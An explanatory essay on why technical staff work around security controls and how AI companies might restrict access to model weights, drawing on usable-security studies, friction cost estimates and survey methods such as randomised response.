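# Security workarounds by technical staff, and how to restrict access to AI model weights without provoking them

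## Controls, workarounds and access to model weights

A security workaround is a deliberate departure from a security rule or mechanism, made to get work done and not to cause harm. Office workers write down passwords that they cannot remember. Nursing-home staff enter a large drug dose as several smaller ones because the ordering software blocks the full amount. Researchers in usable security, the field that studies how people cope with security measures, have recorded workarounds since the late 1990s. Workarounds now matter to companies that develop artificial intelligence because their researchers need to open the files containing model weights, which are among the most valuable things these companies own.

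### Workarounds, mistakes and malicious acts

A *control* is any rule or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a security failure, such as an approval step or a blocked network port. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *security control* about as broadly, as any safeguard or countermeasure that an organisation prescribes to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, so locked doors and written rules both count.

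*Friction* is the time, attention and delay that a control adds to someone's main task. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, grades the security of AI developers on five levels. At the second level, staff confirm their identity with a hardware key for every sensitive action, or for any action they attempt after a short interval such as 60 seconds. Touching the key once takes little effort, but doing so forty times during a debugging session slows the work and breaks concentration.

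*Compliance* means doing what a control requires. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, criticise earlier research for treating it as a yes-or-no matter. At a multinational company, they found employees who thought the official policy unworkable and devised their own safeguards. These employees did not comply, but they still cared about security. The paper also lists three causes of non-compliance: staff do not know the rule or the risk, compliance is too burdensome, or compliance is impossible. An employee who has never heard of a rule cannot deliberately depart from it, so only the last two causes produce workarounds in the strict sense.

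*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) retells a case from an earlier study, in which a hotel chain limited email attachments on its staff network to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked common social networking functions. Sales and marketing staff could not deal with customers properly under these limits, so some of them quietly used the much faster guest network. One marketing manager personally paid for a private connection from home, with the tacit support of the manager's immediate boss and the hotel's general manager.

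Two incidents that RAND cites differ from workarounds. In 2023 the press reported that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Nobody had chosen to depart from a control. In 2012 a woman was sentenced to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets from Motorola before boarding a plane to China. Her act was malicious, and easing the company's procedures would not have prevented it.

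Workarounds are harder to define than these examples suggest. Alter's definition is wider than the one used here. It covers any goal-driven change to a way of working that gets round an obstacle, even if the goal is personal. It excludes mistakes and attacks by outsiders but includes dishonest insiders, and Alter concedes that the line between a workaround and an insider's unethical or illegal act is sometimes unclear. He mentions a field technician who records his own error as the customer's, which he calls simply lying. The narrower definition suits the design of access controls better because it ties the word to a cause that a designer can address. For example, a larger attachment limit would probably have kept some of the hotel's staff on the company network.

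The right remedy for a workaround depends on why someone used it, but the reason has much less bearing on the damage. RAND points out that a thief can steal an AI model from a less secure extra copy, however well the main copy is protected, and that risk is the same whatever the researcher's reason for making the extra copy.

### Model weights and the people who load them

A trained AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called *model weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A comparatively small program uses the weights to turn an input into an output. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. Engineers also periodically save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, so that they can resume after a fault or compare earlier and later states. A developer therefore holds many sets of weights for each model, and a checkpoint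 from late in training is probably worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

Theft matters partly because it spares the thief the cost of training a model. RAND reports training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost for leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. To run a model, someone who has the weights needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. In 2024 RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

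The other part is control over use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in a May 2025 post that stolen weights could let people use its models without the protections it applies to its own service. Refusals trained into the model are weak protection because further training can remove them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, notes this problem and adds that nobody can recall a model after release. Both points also apply to leaked models. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

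Denying almost everyone access to the weights file works for many purposes, and RAND observes that most uses of a model do not need flexible read access to its weights. Research is harder to accommodate because it often involves working with the weights directly. An engineer debugging a failed training run wants to see the numbers inside the model at the point where the run went wrong. Fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) changes the weights and produces new checkpoints.

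Deep access also helps evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that they get the most accurate results when they can work with a model's internals as well as its replies. Fine-tuning the model with their own loss function (the formula that scores how far an output is from the desired one) helps them test for hidden behaviours. Interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, depends on internals almost by definition. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), the weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but questions about how training data shaped a model often also require checkpoints, training data or gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result).

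Here researchers and security staff need opposite things from the same function. RAND warns that an engineer could easily use an interface that accepts any loss function to extract the weights, and *Expanding External Access* concedes that access to internals carries the greatest security risk. It suggests interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, and evaluations on the developer's premises. These measures reduce the conflict but probably do not remove it, because much of the value of such access comes from being able to try things nobody planned for.

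### A researcher's day, before and after

A fictional interpretability researcher at an AI company is studying a model that, part-way through fine-tuning, began giving confident wrong answers to a class of questions it used to handle well. She wants to compare a checkpoint from before the change with one from after. The controls she works under come from RAND's benchmarks and Anthropic's longer May 2025 report on its own protections, but her habits and the timings are guesses.

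Before the strict regime, her company works at RAND's second security level, which is sound industry practice. The weights are stored on servers, never on laptops. Everyone on the relevant development team has access, and the system logs each use. She connects from the internal network, touches her hardware key and copies both checkpoints to a separate server where her group keeps its tools. RAND expects and accepts such copying at this level, provided that the copies meet the same requirements as the original. By ten o'clock she is reading activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes text. Her first idea is wrong, so she changes four lines of code and runs it again. She does this perhaps thirty times before evening, tries a short fine-tuning run to test her explanation, and leaves both copies on the server because she will want them in the morning.

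Then the company adopts a strict *weight-access regime*, a set of controls on who may load, read, copy or move model weights, and how. It combines RAND's third level with Anthropic's two-party control.

She now starts her day by requesting access. She authenticates with her key, writes a justification and waits for a second person to authorise the request. Suppose that person is in a meeting and she waits forty minutes. Anthropic's report does not say how long approvals take, though how disruptive this step is depends almost entirely on that.

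With access granted, she finds that her usual software is off limits. At its third level RAND permits three ways of working with weights:

- through services that the security team has reviewed, which carry out only certain operations;
- with any code she likes, in an environment that lets very little data out;
- on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

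RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools fit none of these because they give the user the full weights. She spends the rest of the morning adapting her code to the output-limited environment, which RAND would open to at most 100 people.

The researcher next runs into the output limit. One of RAND's examples is a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. If each layer of her model passes on 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, then one layer's activations take up 20 kilobytes per token. Exporting the activations of just one of the model's dozens of layers would use up the quota after 50,000 tokens, or about 37,000 words of text. She can do most of the analysis inside the environment and export only summaries, as the designers intend, but every chart she views also counts against the quota.

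After lunch her permission has timed out, so she writes a new justification and finds a new approver. At three she discovers that the environment cannot return a quantity she needs. Changing code that touches the weights requires approval from at least two people and a security review that RAND warns "may introduce a significant delay". She thinks of copying the weights to the old server, but the system blocks it. Staff at this level cannot make another copy on their own, and an authorised copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. By six o'clock she has tested five ideas.

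These delays hurt her because her work consists of many small trials, and a pause before each one sets her back by more than the length of the pause. Few of them would trouble someone who loaded weights once a month. The delays are also where workarounds would start. Even with no ill will, she might ask for broader permission than today's task needs, save extra material while she has access, or agree with a colleague to approve each other's requests without reading them.

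Experts disagree about how bad such a day would be. RAND interviewed 32 of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. Some said that rate limits on output are extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others said they are ineffective and severely harm it. Some wanted the number of people with access cut to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND believes that well-made restricted interfaces can ease much of the trade-off between security and legitimate work.

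Anthropic reports that its stricter review of code changes did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but it gives no measurement. In a 2026 post on version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic added that the whole standard had proved feasible. This is evidence that a company can run such controls, but weaker evidence about the burden on its staff. The 2025 report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work. Anthropic may well have permitted some of those bypasses, but their presence on the list suggests that the controls did not fit all the work.

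### Where the research began

A security officer who finds two forgotten checkpoints on a side server may well conclude that the researcher was careless. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse set out to test that kind of conclusion in "Users Are Not the Enemy" (1999), a study of passwords. Much of the later research builds on it. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of one technology company, then held 30 in-depth interviews at that company and a construction company.

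At the time, security departments tended to regard users as inherently insecure and told them as little as possible about threats and security mechanisms. Adams and Sasse agreed that users behaved insecurely but disputed the explanation. Half of their questionnaire respondents wrote passwords down in some form, and half used linked series such as a name followed by 1, 2 and 3. Employees said they wrote passwords down or chose ones that were easy to guess because they were forced to change them every month. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for people who worked in groups and wanted shared ones, while staff at the construction company rejected group passwords for personal material such as email.

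The study found that most users behaved securely when they could see a reason to. Construction staff, who worked with low security and visible threats, took exemplary care of their own passwords. The most worrying effect for a designer is that people who had to get round one rule thought less of the company's security as a whole and disclosed passwords more readily. Security staff took this as proof of carelessness and tightened the rules, which added effort and led to more evasion.

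The study relies on self-reports, so it cannot show how often friction rather than indifference caused the behavior people described. One interviewee admitted to using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed for any problem, which is hard to call a good-faith workaround. The study's central complaint still applies, though. RAND's second level, published 25 years later, gives changing passwords every several months as an example of a rule to enforce.

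Restricting access to model weights starts with estimating how much effort each control will require from staff, who are willing to spend only so much effort on security (their compliance budget), and with finding the workarounds that already exist. The next step is to examine earlier controls in hospitals, defence, software development and research computing to see what tends to fail and which designs people keep following. Forecasting how machine-learning researchers will respond comes last because direct studies of them are lacking, so the forecast has to rely on the earlier steps.

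## Estimating what a control costs the people under it

The fictional interpretability researcher lost time at several points in her day. A security officer who reviewed her controls one at a time might well find each of them reasonable, but the delays add up over the day. To estimate how much a new control will burden staff, a designer has to count the controls they already live with.

### The compliance budget

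The limit on people's effort is usually called the compliance budget, after Beautement, Sasse and Wonham's *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The decision depended on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the employee personally, and on those the employee perceived for the organisation. Anticipated drawbacks counted as well as actual ones. Someone who once waited two days for an approval may avoid making another request even if approvals now take ten minutes.

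Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a point, beyond which their compliance drops. If so, staff may evade a control that takes ten seconds because slower ones have already used up their patience. In that case, redesigning the ten-second control would not address the cause.

The threshold can move. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on the earlier study for four ways to influence the decision: design, culture, monitoring and sanctions. Better design reduces the effort each act of compliance takes, and culture affects how much effort people think security deserves. Monitoring and sanctions make evasion riskier but don't make the control any faster to use.

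Beautement and colleagues want managers to treat the compliance budget like a financial one and spend it where compliance matters most. A company that guards model weights might stop forcing staff to change passwords every few months. It could then expect them to be more patient about getting a second person's approval before copying a checkpoint.

### What employees of an energy company reported

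Seventeen interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how often they do. In a larger study, Kirlappos and colleagues drew on 126 interviews with US and UK staff of a large energy company, then surveyed 1,256 employees. They found the same three causes of non-compliance as the later shadow-security study.

The most familiar workarounds arose where controls demanded a lot of time or effort. Half of the employees shared passwords with colleagues who needed a system for work but lacked permission, because changing the permission "would take ages". Some managers thought it normal for newcomers to a project to use someone else's login. Fifty-three percent of employees had put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB sticks, which were quicker to use than the company's encrypted ones.

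Some of these choices were less safe than staff believed. Some employees wiped the stick straight afterwards, but staff generally did not realise how easily someone who found a lost stick could recover deleted files. Others kept sensitive files on laptops because they believed the Windows password protected them. In other cases staff could not comply, because the encrypted sticks were too small for the files or the network drive was full.

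Of the three causes, only high cost can be measured in time. Timing people at work will not show why they avoid a USB stick with too little storage, so a designer should ask whether each task is possible under the control before asking how long it takes. The fictional researcher faced an impossible task when her new environment could not return a quantity she needed.

The survey asked employees what they would do if a group had to share a large volume of files before a deadline, some members lacked permission, and everyone knew that arranging access took about a week. The largest share, 32.6%, chose to email the restricted archive to the whole group. They rated this response four out of five for severity. In their comments, most respondents described the harm from missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the harm from a breach as only potential.

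The survey offered four courses of action, all against policy, so it shows which workaround people preferred, not how many would have waited the week. The 32.6% figure is also not far above the 25% that random choice among four options would give. The interview figures are self-reports from a single company, which had promised no reprisals. The severity rating is probably the most useful result, because it shows that many employees chose a breach they knew to be serious.

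### When refusing is rational

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss per user is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A daily precaution that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

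Herley's general condition is that advice is worth following only if

*cost of following it < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

with both sides measured over the same period. He complains that security experts usually check only that the right-hand side is above zero.

He used phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, as a real example. He put US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that would pay for less than three minutes of each person's time a year. If everyone spent one minute a day on a precaution, their time would cost $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. Most banks also appeared to reimburse victims, so users had even less to gain from taking precautions.

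Herley's argument is weaker for controls that deter attackers. He reports that practically all certificate errors, which browsers show when they cannot verify a site, are false alarms. He also observes that phishing sites go without certificates because attackers prefer that to risking the warning. The warning therefore has some effect that a count of users saved from harm would miss. A company that has never lost its weights has the same difficulty telling which of its controls helped prevent a loss.

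A bigger difference is that Herley's users reject a trade-off that is bad for users as a whole, whereas a strict control on AI researchers may well be a good one for the company and the public, because theft of a leading model could do great harm. But the researcher puts up with the friction and would suffer only a small part of the loss from a theft, so the control can pass Herley's test for the organisation and still fail it for her.

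### A worked estimate

Suppose 200 people at an AI company each face 12 security interruptions a day, such as hardware-key prompts and written justifications, and each interruption takes 90 seconds. Each person loses 18 minutes a day. Together they lose 60 hours a day, the working time of seven or eight full-time employees.

Few security chiefs seem to make this calculation. For *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough* (2023), Hielscher, Menges and colleagues held workshops with 30 of them in Switzerland and asked how long their employees spent on authentication each day. Answers ranged from zero to 15 minutes, and most of the chiefs admitted they had never thought about how much friction authentication could cause.

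The 18 minutes cover only the checks. People also need time to get back into their work, and for some checks they have to wait for someone else. The table adds both, using round figures that a company would have to replace with its own.

| Cost | Assumption | Minutes per person per day | Staff-hours per day for 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the checks | 12 checks of 90 seconds | 18 | 60 |
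| Resuming the task | 2 minutes after each check | 24 | 80 |
| Waiting for approval | one 40-minute wait, half of it lost | 20 | 67 |
| Total | | 62 | 207 |

The resumption time matters most here and is the hardest to observe. Each additional minute of it adds 40 staff-hours a day. A prompt that appears while someone is opening email in the morning may take almost no time to recover from, but one in the middle of a debugging session could take far more than two minutes. The waiting figure depends on whether people have other useful work to do meanwhile.

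Most of the other inputs are easier to get. Telemetry, the records that systems keep automatically, can show the number of prompts, how long each one stays open and how long each request waits for approval. Design also affects these figures. Sasse and Rashid (2021), in *Human Factors*, explain that most people can remember a six-digit code while they type it, but with a longer code they have to look back and forth, which takes more time and causes more errors.

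An average can hide the burden on the people most likely to find a workaround. Suppose that 40 of the 200 employees debug models and face 40 interruptions a day, while the other 160 face five. The average is still 12 and the total still 60 staff-hours, but each person in the first group loses an hour a day to the checks alone, compared with seven and a half minutes for each person in the second. If each person has a separate compliance budget, the 40 who debug models will use theirs up first, and they are also the people who handle the weights.

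An average also hides rare, long delays. If an employee waits a week for access four times a year and loses a tenth of that time, the loss averages about four minutes a day over 220 working days, less than a quarter of the time the checks take. Yet the employees who chose to email a restricted archive were facing a week's wait for access. A designer should therefore list the longest waits separately, along with the deadlines they are likely to affect.

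Staff may also rearrange their work to meet a control less often, which makes the figures look better. Hielscher and colleagues recount an earlier study in which employees began to do this because they experienced authentication as a "wall of disruption". A researcher who runs ten experiments a day instead of thirty will trigger fewer prompts, so her telemetry will show less friction even though the control now prevents twenty experiments a day.

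To compare the total with the benefit, the company can put a price on its employees' time. At an assumed $200 an hour, 207 staff-hours a day cost $9.1 million over 220 working days. Leaving out waiting and resumption lowers the count to 60 staff-hours a day and the cost to $2.6 million, less than a third of the full amount. If a theft of weights would cost the company $300 million, the controls would have to cut the annual probability of theft by about 3 percentage points to justify the higher figure and by about 0.9 points to justify the lower one. The $300 million is only a placeholder. The company would still have its own copy of the weights, so its loss could be smaller than the cost of training, while the harm to the public could be much greater.

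### When staff respond to the cost

These estimates assume that everyone continues to comply, but a burdensome control makes that less certain. *Modelling the Human and Technological Costs and Benefits of USB Memory Stick Security* (Beautement, Coles and colleagues, 2009) examines the trade-off between confidentiality and ease of use with a model similar to those that central banks use to set interest rates. A central bank that raises rates to restrain inflation accepts slower growth. Similarly, an organisation that spends money and effort on keeping files confidential can make them harder for staff to use.

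A stricter control can take more staff time and protect less if employees respond by skipping it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Employees make 1,000 file transfers a month, and encrypting one takes two minutes. If they encrypt 900, they spend 30 hours and leave 100 transfers unencrypted. The company then requires a longer passphrase, which raises the time to five minutes, and employees encrypt only 500. They now spend nearly 42 hours and leave 500 transfers unencrypted.

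Real employees may not react so sharply. The answer depends on how compliance changes as friction rises, which a company can learn only by observing its own staff. Over half of the energy company's employees had used unencrypted sticks, which suggests that a company should at least not assume full compliance.

### Sanctions, excuses and training

Many security managers would reject this approach and say that employees break rules because they expect to get away with it, have convinced themselves it is justified, or do not understand the danger. These explanations deserve more consideration at a company that guards model weights than they might in an ordinary office.

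The oldest approach, deterrence, assumes that people break rules when punishment looks unlikely or mild, so it tries to make punishment more certain or more severe. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules. Carrying out the threat would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month. They take this as a sign that "comply or die" does not work, but a defender of deterrence could fairly reply that the company never tested it, because employees knew the threat was empty. An AI company where only a few dozen people use the weights can make detection much more likely by logging every use, and those people have well-paid careers to lose.

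*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) tested another explanation alongside sanctions. Criminologists use "neutralisation" to mean the excuses people make for breaking a rule they generally accept, such as that nobody got hurt, that there was no choice, or that a colleague needed help. The energy company's employees gave similar reasons, saying that nothing bad had happened before and that the company would rather have a breach than let work stop. Friction may therefore be partly an excuse, and interviewees have a motive to blame a slow system instead of their own convenience.

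Training can correct real misunderstandings of risk. A short explanation could be enough for an employee who thinks that wiping a USB stick destroys the data. Researchers may similarly underestimate how much a thief could do with a late checkpoint. Even Kirlappos and Sasse, who criticise command-and-control security, say that non-compliant employees act responsibly when they recognise a risk and the burden on them is reasonable. On that view, an employer has to meet both conditions.

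Some of the Swiss security chiefs thought the time was part of the job. One told Hielscher and colleagues that an employee who does not accept it "is not aware enough" and needs more awareness training. Another wanted to forbid developers from installing tools with administrator rights. This attitude has some justification, since a security chief answers for harms that a developer never sees, and an employee's annoyance is poor evidence that a control is not worthwhile.

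The chiefs' faith in training has less support, including from the chiefs themselves. They told Hielscher and colleagues that awareness activities were necessary, at least for compliance, but that they had not found them effective in changing behaviour. These chiefs were interested enough in the human side of security to attend the workshops, so others may give friction even less thought. For *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*, Hielscher and Parkin (2024) set out to interview 15 full-time managers of awareness programmes because it was unclear what these managers based their work on.

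The belief that employees are careless still persists. *Study: CISOs Fight AI-Driven Social Engineering Without Executive Backing* (Fame Systems, 2026) reports a survey of 200 security chiefs by the vendor Metacompliance, in which more than two-thirds called their own employees the biggest security risk. The survey measured the chiefs' opinions and did not test whether they were right.

### Telling the explanations apart

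Existing evidence rules out the simplest version of each explanation. Some employees chose to email the archive and rated that choice a serious breach, so ignorance cannot explain what they did. The encrypted sticks were too small, which neither punishment nor training would have fixed. But friction alone does not explain why people thought a wiped stick was safe.

Separating friction from excuses is harder. People say that the control was too slow in both cases, so interviews are unlikely to settle which it was. A company that introduces controls to one team at a time could run a better test. It would give a burdensome new control to randomly chosen teams, then use telemetry to measure how well all teams followed an older, unrelated control whose friction and penalties had not changed. If people have a limited amount of effort to spend on all controls combined, the teams with the new control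 should begin to neglect the old one. Deterrence alone would not explain this, since the penalty for ignoring the old control and the chance of being caught have not changed.

The company could also change one feature of the control at a time. Faster approvals with the same monitoring would show how much friction matters, and closer monitoring with the original approval times would show how much deterrence matters. The result of the second change would be harder to interpret, because staff who fear detection may move their workarounds to places the company does not watch.

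One explanation is unlikely to rule out the others. The compliance budget already includes monitoring and sanctions among the factors that affect people's decisions, so proof that punishment works would not refute it. The practical disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Kirlappos and colleagues would make the control workable, then explain its value, and visibly punish those who still abuse the company's trust. That order seems right for access to model weights, because penalties for evading an impossible rule would fall on people who have no good way to do their jobs.

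The word "budget" suggests more precision than the research has. Beautement and colleagues inferred the budget from interviews, and Kirlappos and colleagues used it to interpret theirs, but neither team quantified it. Hielscher and colleagues mention a proposed tool for tracking how much effort employees spend on security, but even a good record of that effort would not show how much more they were willing to spend. The "risk budget" that Liu, Wang and Camp propose in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives* is a different concept, a way of rewarding employees who keep to the level of risk that the organisation has chosen.

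A designer therefore cannot look up whether 18 minutes a day is too much. The limit probably differs between a researcher who loads weights once a month and one who loads them all day, and it probably changes for the same researcher before and after a deadline. It is safer to add one control at a time and treat any drop in compliance with the older controls as a sign that the total burden is too high.

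## Finding out which workarounds already exist

To tell whether a new control has made staff neglect an older one, a company needs to know how they treated the older one before. It also needs to know what each workaround is for. If the security team closes the fictional researcher's side server without asking why her group kept checkpoints there, the group will still have to do the same work and may well keep the copies somewhere less visible.

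A sensible order is to list the tasks that each control affects, read the existing logs, watch and interview staff, survey them anonymously, and compare the results. The first two steps take little effort, disturb nobody, and give interviewers specific things to ask about.

### Listing tasks and reading logs

Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017) point out in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* that security managers usually rely on the official description of how work is done, while daily practice differs. A list of tasks based only on the policy will therefore tend to omit those where friction is worst. For each control, the investigator should write down which tasks involve it, who does them, how often, and what happens if the control blocks them. For two-person approval of checkpoint access, the list might include comparing two checkpoints, restarting a crashed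 training run at night and handing files to a new colleague. The night-time restart is an obvious problem because every approver may be asleep. A working researcher should read the list as well as a manager, because it contains only the tasks that somebody thought of.

The next step is to read the logs. *How to establish a behavioural baseline* (Norman, 2020) suggests combining incident and audit logs with live data from tools that monitor for information leaving the organisation. For model weights, the investigator could look for large files copied to unlisted servers, sessions left open overnight and approvals that arrive within seconds of the request. All of these can have innocent explanations. A four-second approval may mean that the approver did not read the request, or that the two colleagues had just discussed it.

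Telemetry shows when and how often workarounds happen without relying on anyone's memory, and it can also show how often developers accept permission prompts. It doesn't show why staff use workarounds, and it covers only the systems that the company logs. New monitoring can lead staff to hide their workarounds, so the investigator should start with the existing logs, which date from before staff knew of the inquiry.

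### Watching and asking

Sitting beside someone for a morning reveals habits they no longer notice, such as touching a colleague's hardware key when the colleague is out of the room. Researchers have studied hospital staff this way, but the method is poor at catching rare events. A workaround used on one working day in twenty has only about a 23% chance of turning up during five days of observation. People may also follow the rules more closely while being observed.

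Interviews, which also produced the shadow-security findings, can show why staff use workarounds. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking about the last time a task went badly than by asking whether the person breaks rules. Even so, people reconstruct events when they answer. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, acknowledge that their interviews with 23 security and privacy researchers reflect how the participants remembered, framed and interpreted their own work. They sent the draft to everyone they had interviewed and asked what to add, remove or revise, which led to several clarifications. A company could also let the staff it interviewed review the draft before managers see the findings, so that they can correct it and point out details that identify them.

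### How accurately people report their own behaviour

A questionnaire cannot replace most of this work, because people do not describe their own security behaviour reliably. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers with behavioural data from 122 people in a six-week field study. Only a relatively small number of behaviours showed any correlation between the answers and what people did. Most of these were tasks that require a specific, regular action. People reported several important behaviours inaccurately, which the study links to security almost never being an everyday user's main task.

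By that reasoning, a researcher could probably say fairly accurately whether she locks her screen at lunch, but not how many checkpoint copies she has left on servers since spring. The study covered everyday computer users, not employees who risked discipline, and fear of punishment could make employees' answers less accurate.

Survey respondents can also err in the same direction. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) compared survey answers about software updates with field measurements. *I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) reports that respondents in that study claimed to update faster than the field data showed, and recommended updating even faster. A larger sample would not correct a shared tendency to give flattering answers. *Asking for a Friend* also mentions that Google researchers found the browser warnings that did best in surveys did not always do best in field tests.

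Self-reports still contain some information. In three experiments, *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?* compared people's scores on a questionnaire about their security intentions with their behaviour. People who scored high on the password questions tended to create passwords that could not be cracked quickly, and those who scored high on the updating questions tended to install updates. A questionnaire may therefore show which of two teams is more careful, even if it can't show how many copies either team has made.

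Tests of skill may also fail to predict real outcomes. *Replication challenges in using data logs to validate phishing* (2017) found no relationship between people's performance on a phishing-detection task and security outcomes in logged data, such as the presence of malicious software. The task may be unrealistic, but infections also depend on much besides skill, so the logs are an imperfect measure too. For an AI company, it seems best to use logs, where they exist, to measure how often workarounds happen, and questionnaires mainly to learn why. Questions about frequency should cover a specific action over a short period, such as the past week.

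### Surveys built from real dilemmas

Asking employees whether they follow the data-transfer policy is unreliable because most can guess the approved answer. *Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes how to avoid this problem by interviewing employees first, then basing survey scenarios on the conflicts they describe between security and their work. At a large multinational company, this method revealed important differences between groups of staff and helped to set policy.

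Becker and colleagues describe the design in more detail in their later analysis of 608 responses from one such survey. Each person received three or four scenarios suited to their role. Every answer involved breaking a rule or accepting some other drawback, and several interviewees had described and justified each choice. The researchers used the answers to sort people by whether they dealt with problems by relying on themselves, on colleagues or on existing systems, or felt that their own actions made little difference. A separate scale measured attitude to security, from complying only when forced by technology to actively promoting security.

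The divisions differed. About 63% of participants in sales and services relied on existing systems, compared with 40% across the company. In operations, 55% of the people with the strongest security attitude felt their actions made little difference. More awareness training would probably do little for people who already understand security but doubt their efforts matter.

The comments were probably more useful for finding workarounds than the classification was. One operations employee wrote that teams shared logins "precisely because individual logins might not be working". A security manager can learn from that remark what the workaround is, what causes it and what to repair. The survey collected comments from 267 participants, but they did not represent all views equally. Among people who relied on themselves, 43% commented, compared with 25% of those who relied on existing systems.

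Hypothetical choices also need checking. In *Measuring the Success of Context-Aware Security Behaviour Surveys*, Becker, Parkin and Sasse had two people independently code 516 written comments from one organisation and 195 from another. The coders mostly agreed strongly, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but the researchers still concluded that some of the groupings were questionable. Participants also rated how appropriate the scenarios were, and the second organisation's scenarios scored higher, which suggests that the design had improved.

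A small laboratory should probably keep the dilemmas and the comment box but drop the personality types. Four types and four attitude levels make 16 combinations, so a group of 60 researchers would average fewer than four people in each.

### Randomised response

Some people will not admit to a workaround in an ordinary survey. *Randomised response* protects them by having each person privately flip a coin before answering. On heads they answer yes, whatever the truth, and on tails they answer truthfully. A yes therefore doesn't prove that the person uses a workaround.

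The investigator can still estimate the rate for the group. Half the group should answer yes because of the coin, and the other half should answer yes at the true rate:

*share of yes answers = 0.50 + 0.50 × true rate*

*true rate = (share of yes answers − 0.50) / 0.50*

Suppose the question is whether the respondent has copied a checkpoint to an unapproved place in the past month, and 60% answer yes. The estimated true rate is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 20%. At that rate, two out of three people who answered yes made no such copy.

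This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 respondents, the 95% margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) / 0.50 ≈ 0.14*

or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 6% to 34%. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a margin of about 5.5 points. In a laboratory of 40 people, the coin flips alone would leave a margin of about 28 points even if everybody took part.

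The method also depends on innocent people giving an incriminating answer when they flip heads. If one in ten of them says no instead, the share of yes answers falls from 60% to 55% and the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. Abels and colleagues report that Coutts and Jann, in an earlier comparison, found randomised response problematic and another technique, the *unmatched count*, more promising for surveys that people complete by themselves.

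In an unmatched count, the investigator randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless behaviours, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many apply to them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, the estimated rate of the sensitive behaviour is 20%. This is easier to follow than the coin method, but it is still imprecise with small samples. With 100 people in each group and harmless items that each apply to half of them, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points.

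Abels and colleagues add that some bias remains even in anonymous online surveys. They developed a 13-item questionnaire that measures people's tendency to give flattering answers about security, but validated it only for people without a background in computer science. In a pilot with 41 people, those with such a background judged some behaviours very differently. Their median rating for the social desirability of watching films illegally was 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for the others. The questionnaire is therefore a poor fit for machine-learning researchers.

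### Candour when investigators can punish

After the energy company promised no reprisals, its employees spoke openly about sharing passwords. The study had no comparison group without that promise, so it cannot show how much difference the promise made. Still, a researcher would understandably be cautious if the person asking about side servers could also suspend her access. She might mention only the workarounds that the security team already knew about, and the company might then base its new controls on a reassuring but incomplete record of current practice.

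An amnesty can reduce this risk if staff know before they speak which past acts it covers, who will keep the notes and what the investigator must report. The amnesty should not cover theft. An unprotected copy of the weights is harder to deal with, because the investigator cannot leave it where it is. One solution is to secure the copy without recording who made it, and to tell staff in advance that this will happen. Breaking that promise even once would probably make later interviews much less useful.

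Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous in a small group. Usman and colleagues published only aggregate descriptions of their 23 participants because the research community was small and well connected. The same problem exists inside an AI company, where "an interpretability researcher who works on late checkpoints" might describe only one person. Findings are safer if they refer to tasks rather than people, and an investigator from outside the security team can keep the raw notes.

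Monitoring makes these promises harder to believe. A researcher who has seen a colleague disciplined based on access logs is unlikely to believe that a study using the same logs is harmless. The company cannot stop looking for theft, but it can show the people studying friction only totals by team and task. It should also tell staff which records it keeps and who can connect them to a name. A thief could pose as a busy colleague and claim the amnesty, so the company should exclude theft from it and keep detection running. But punishing every admitted shortcut would mostly teach honest staff to keep quiet.

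### Comparing the sources

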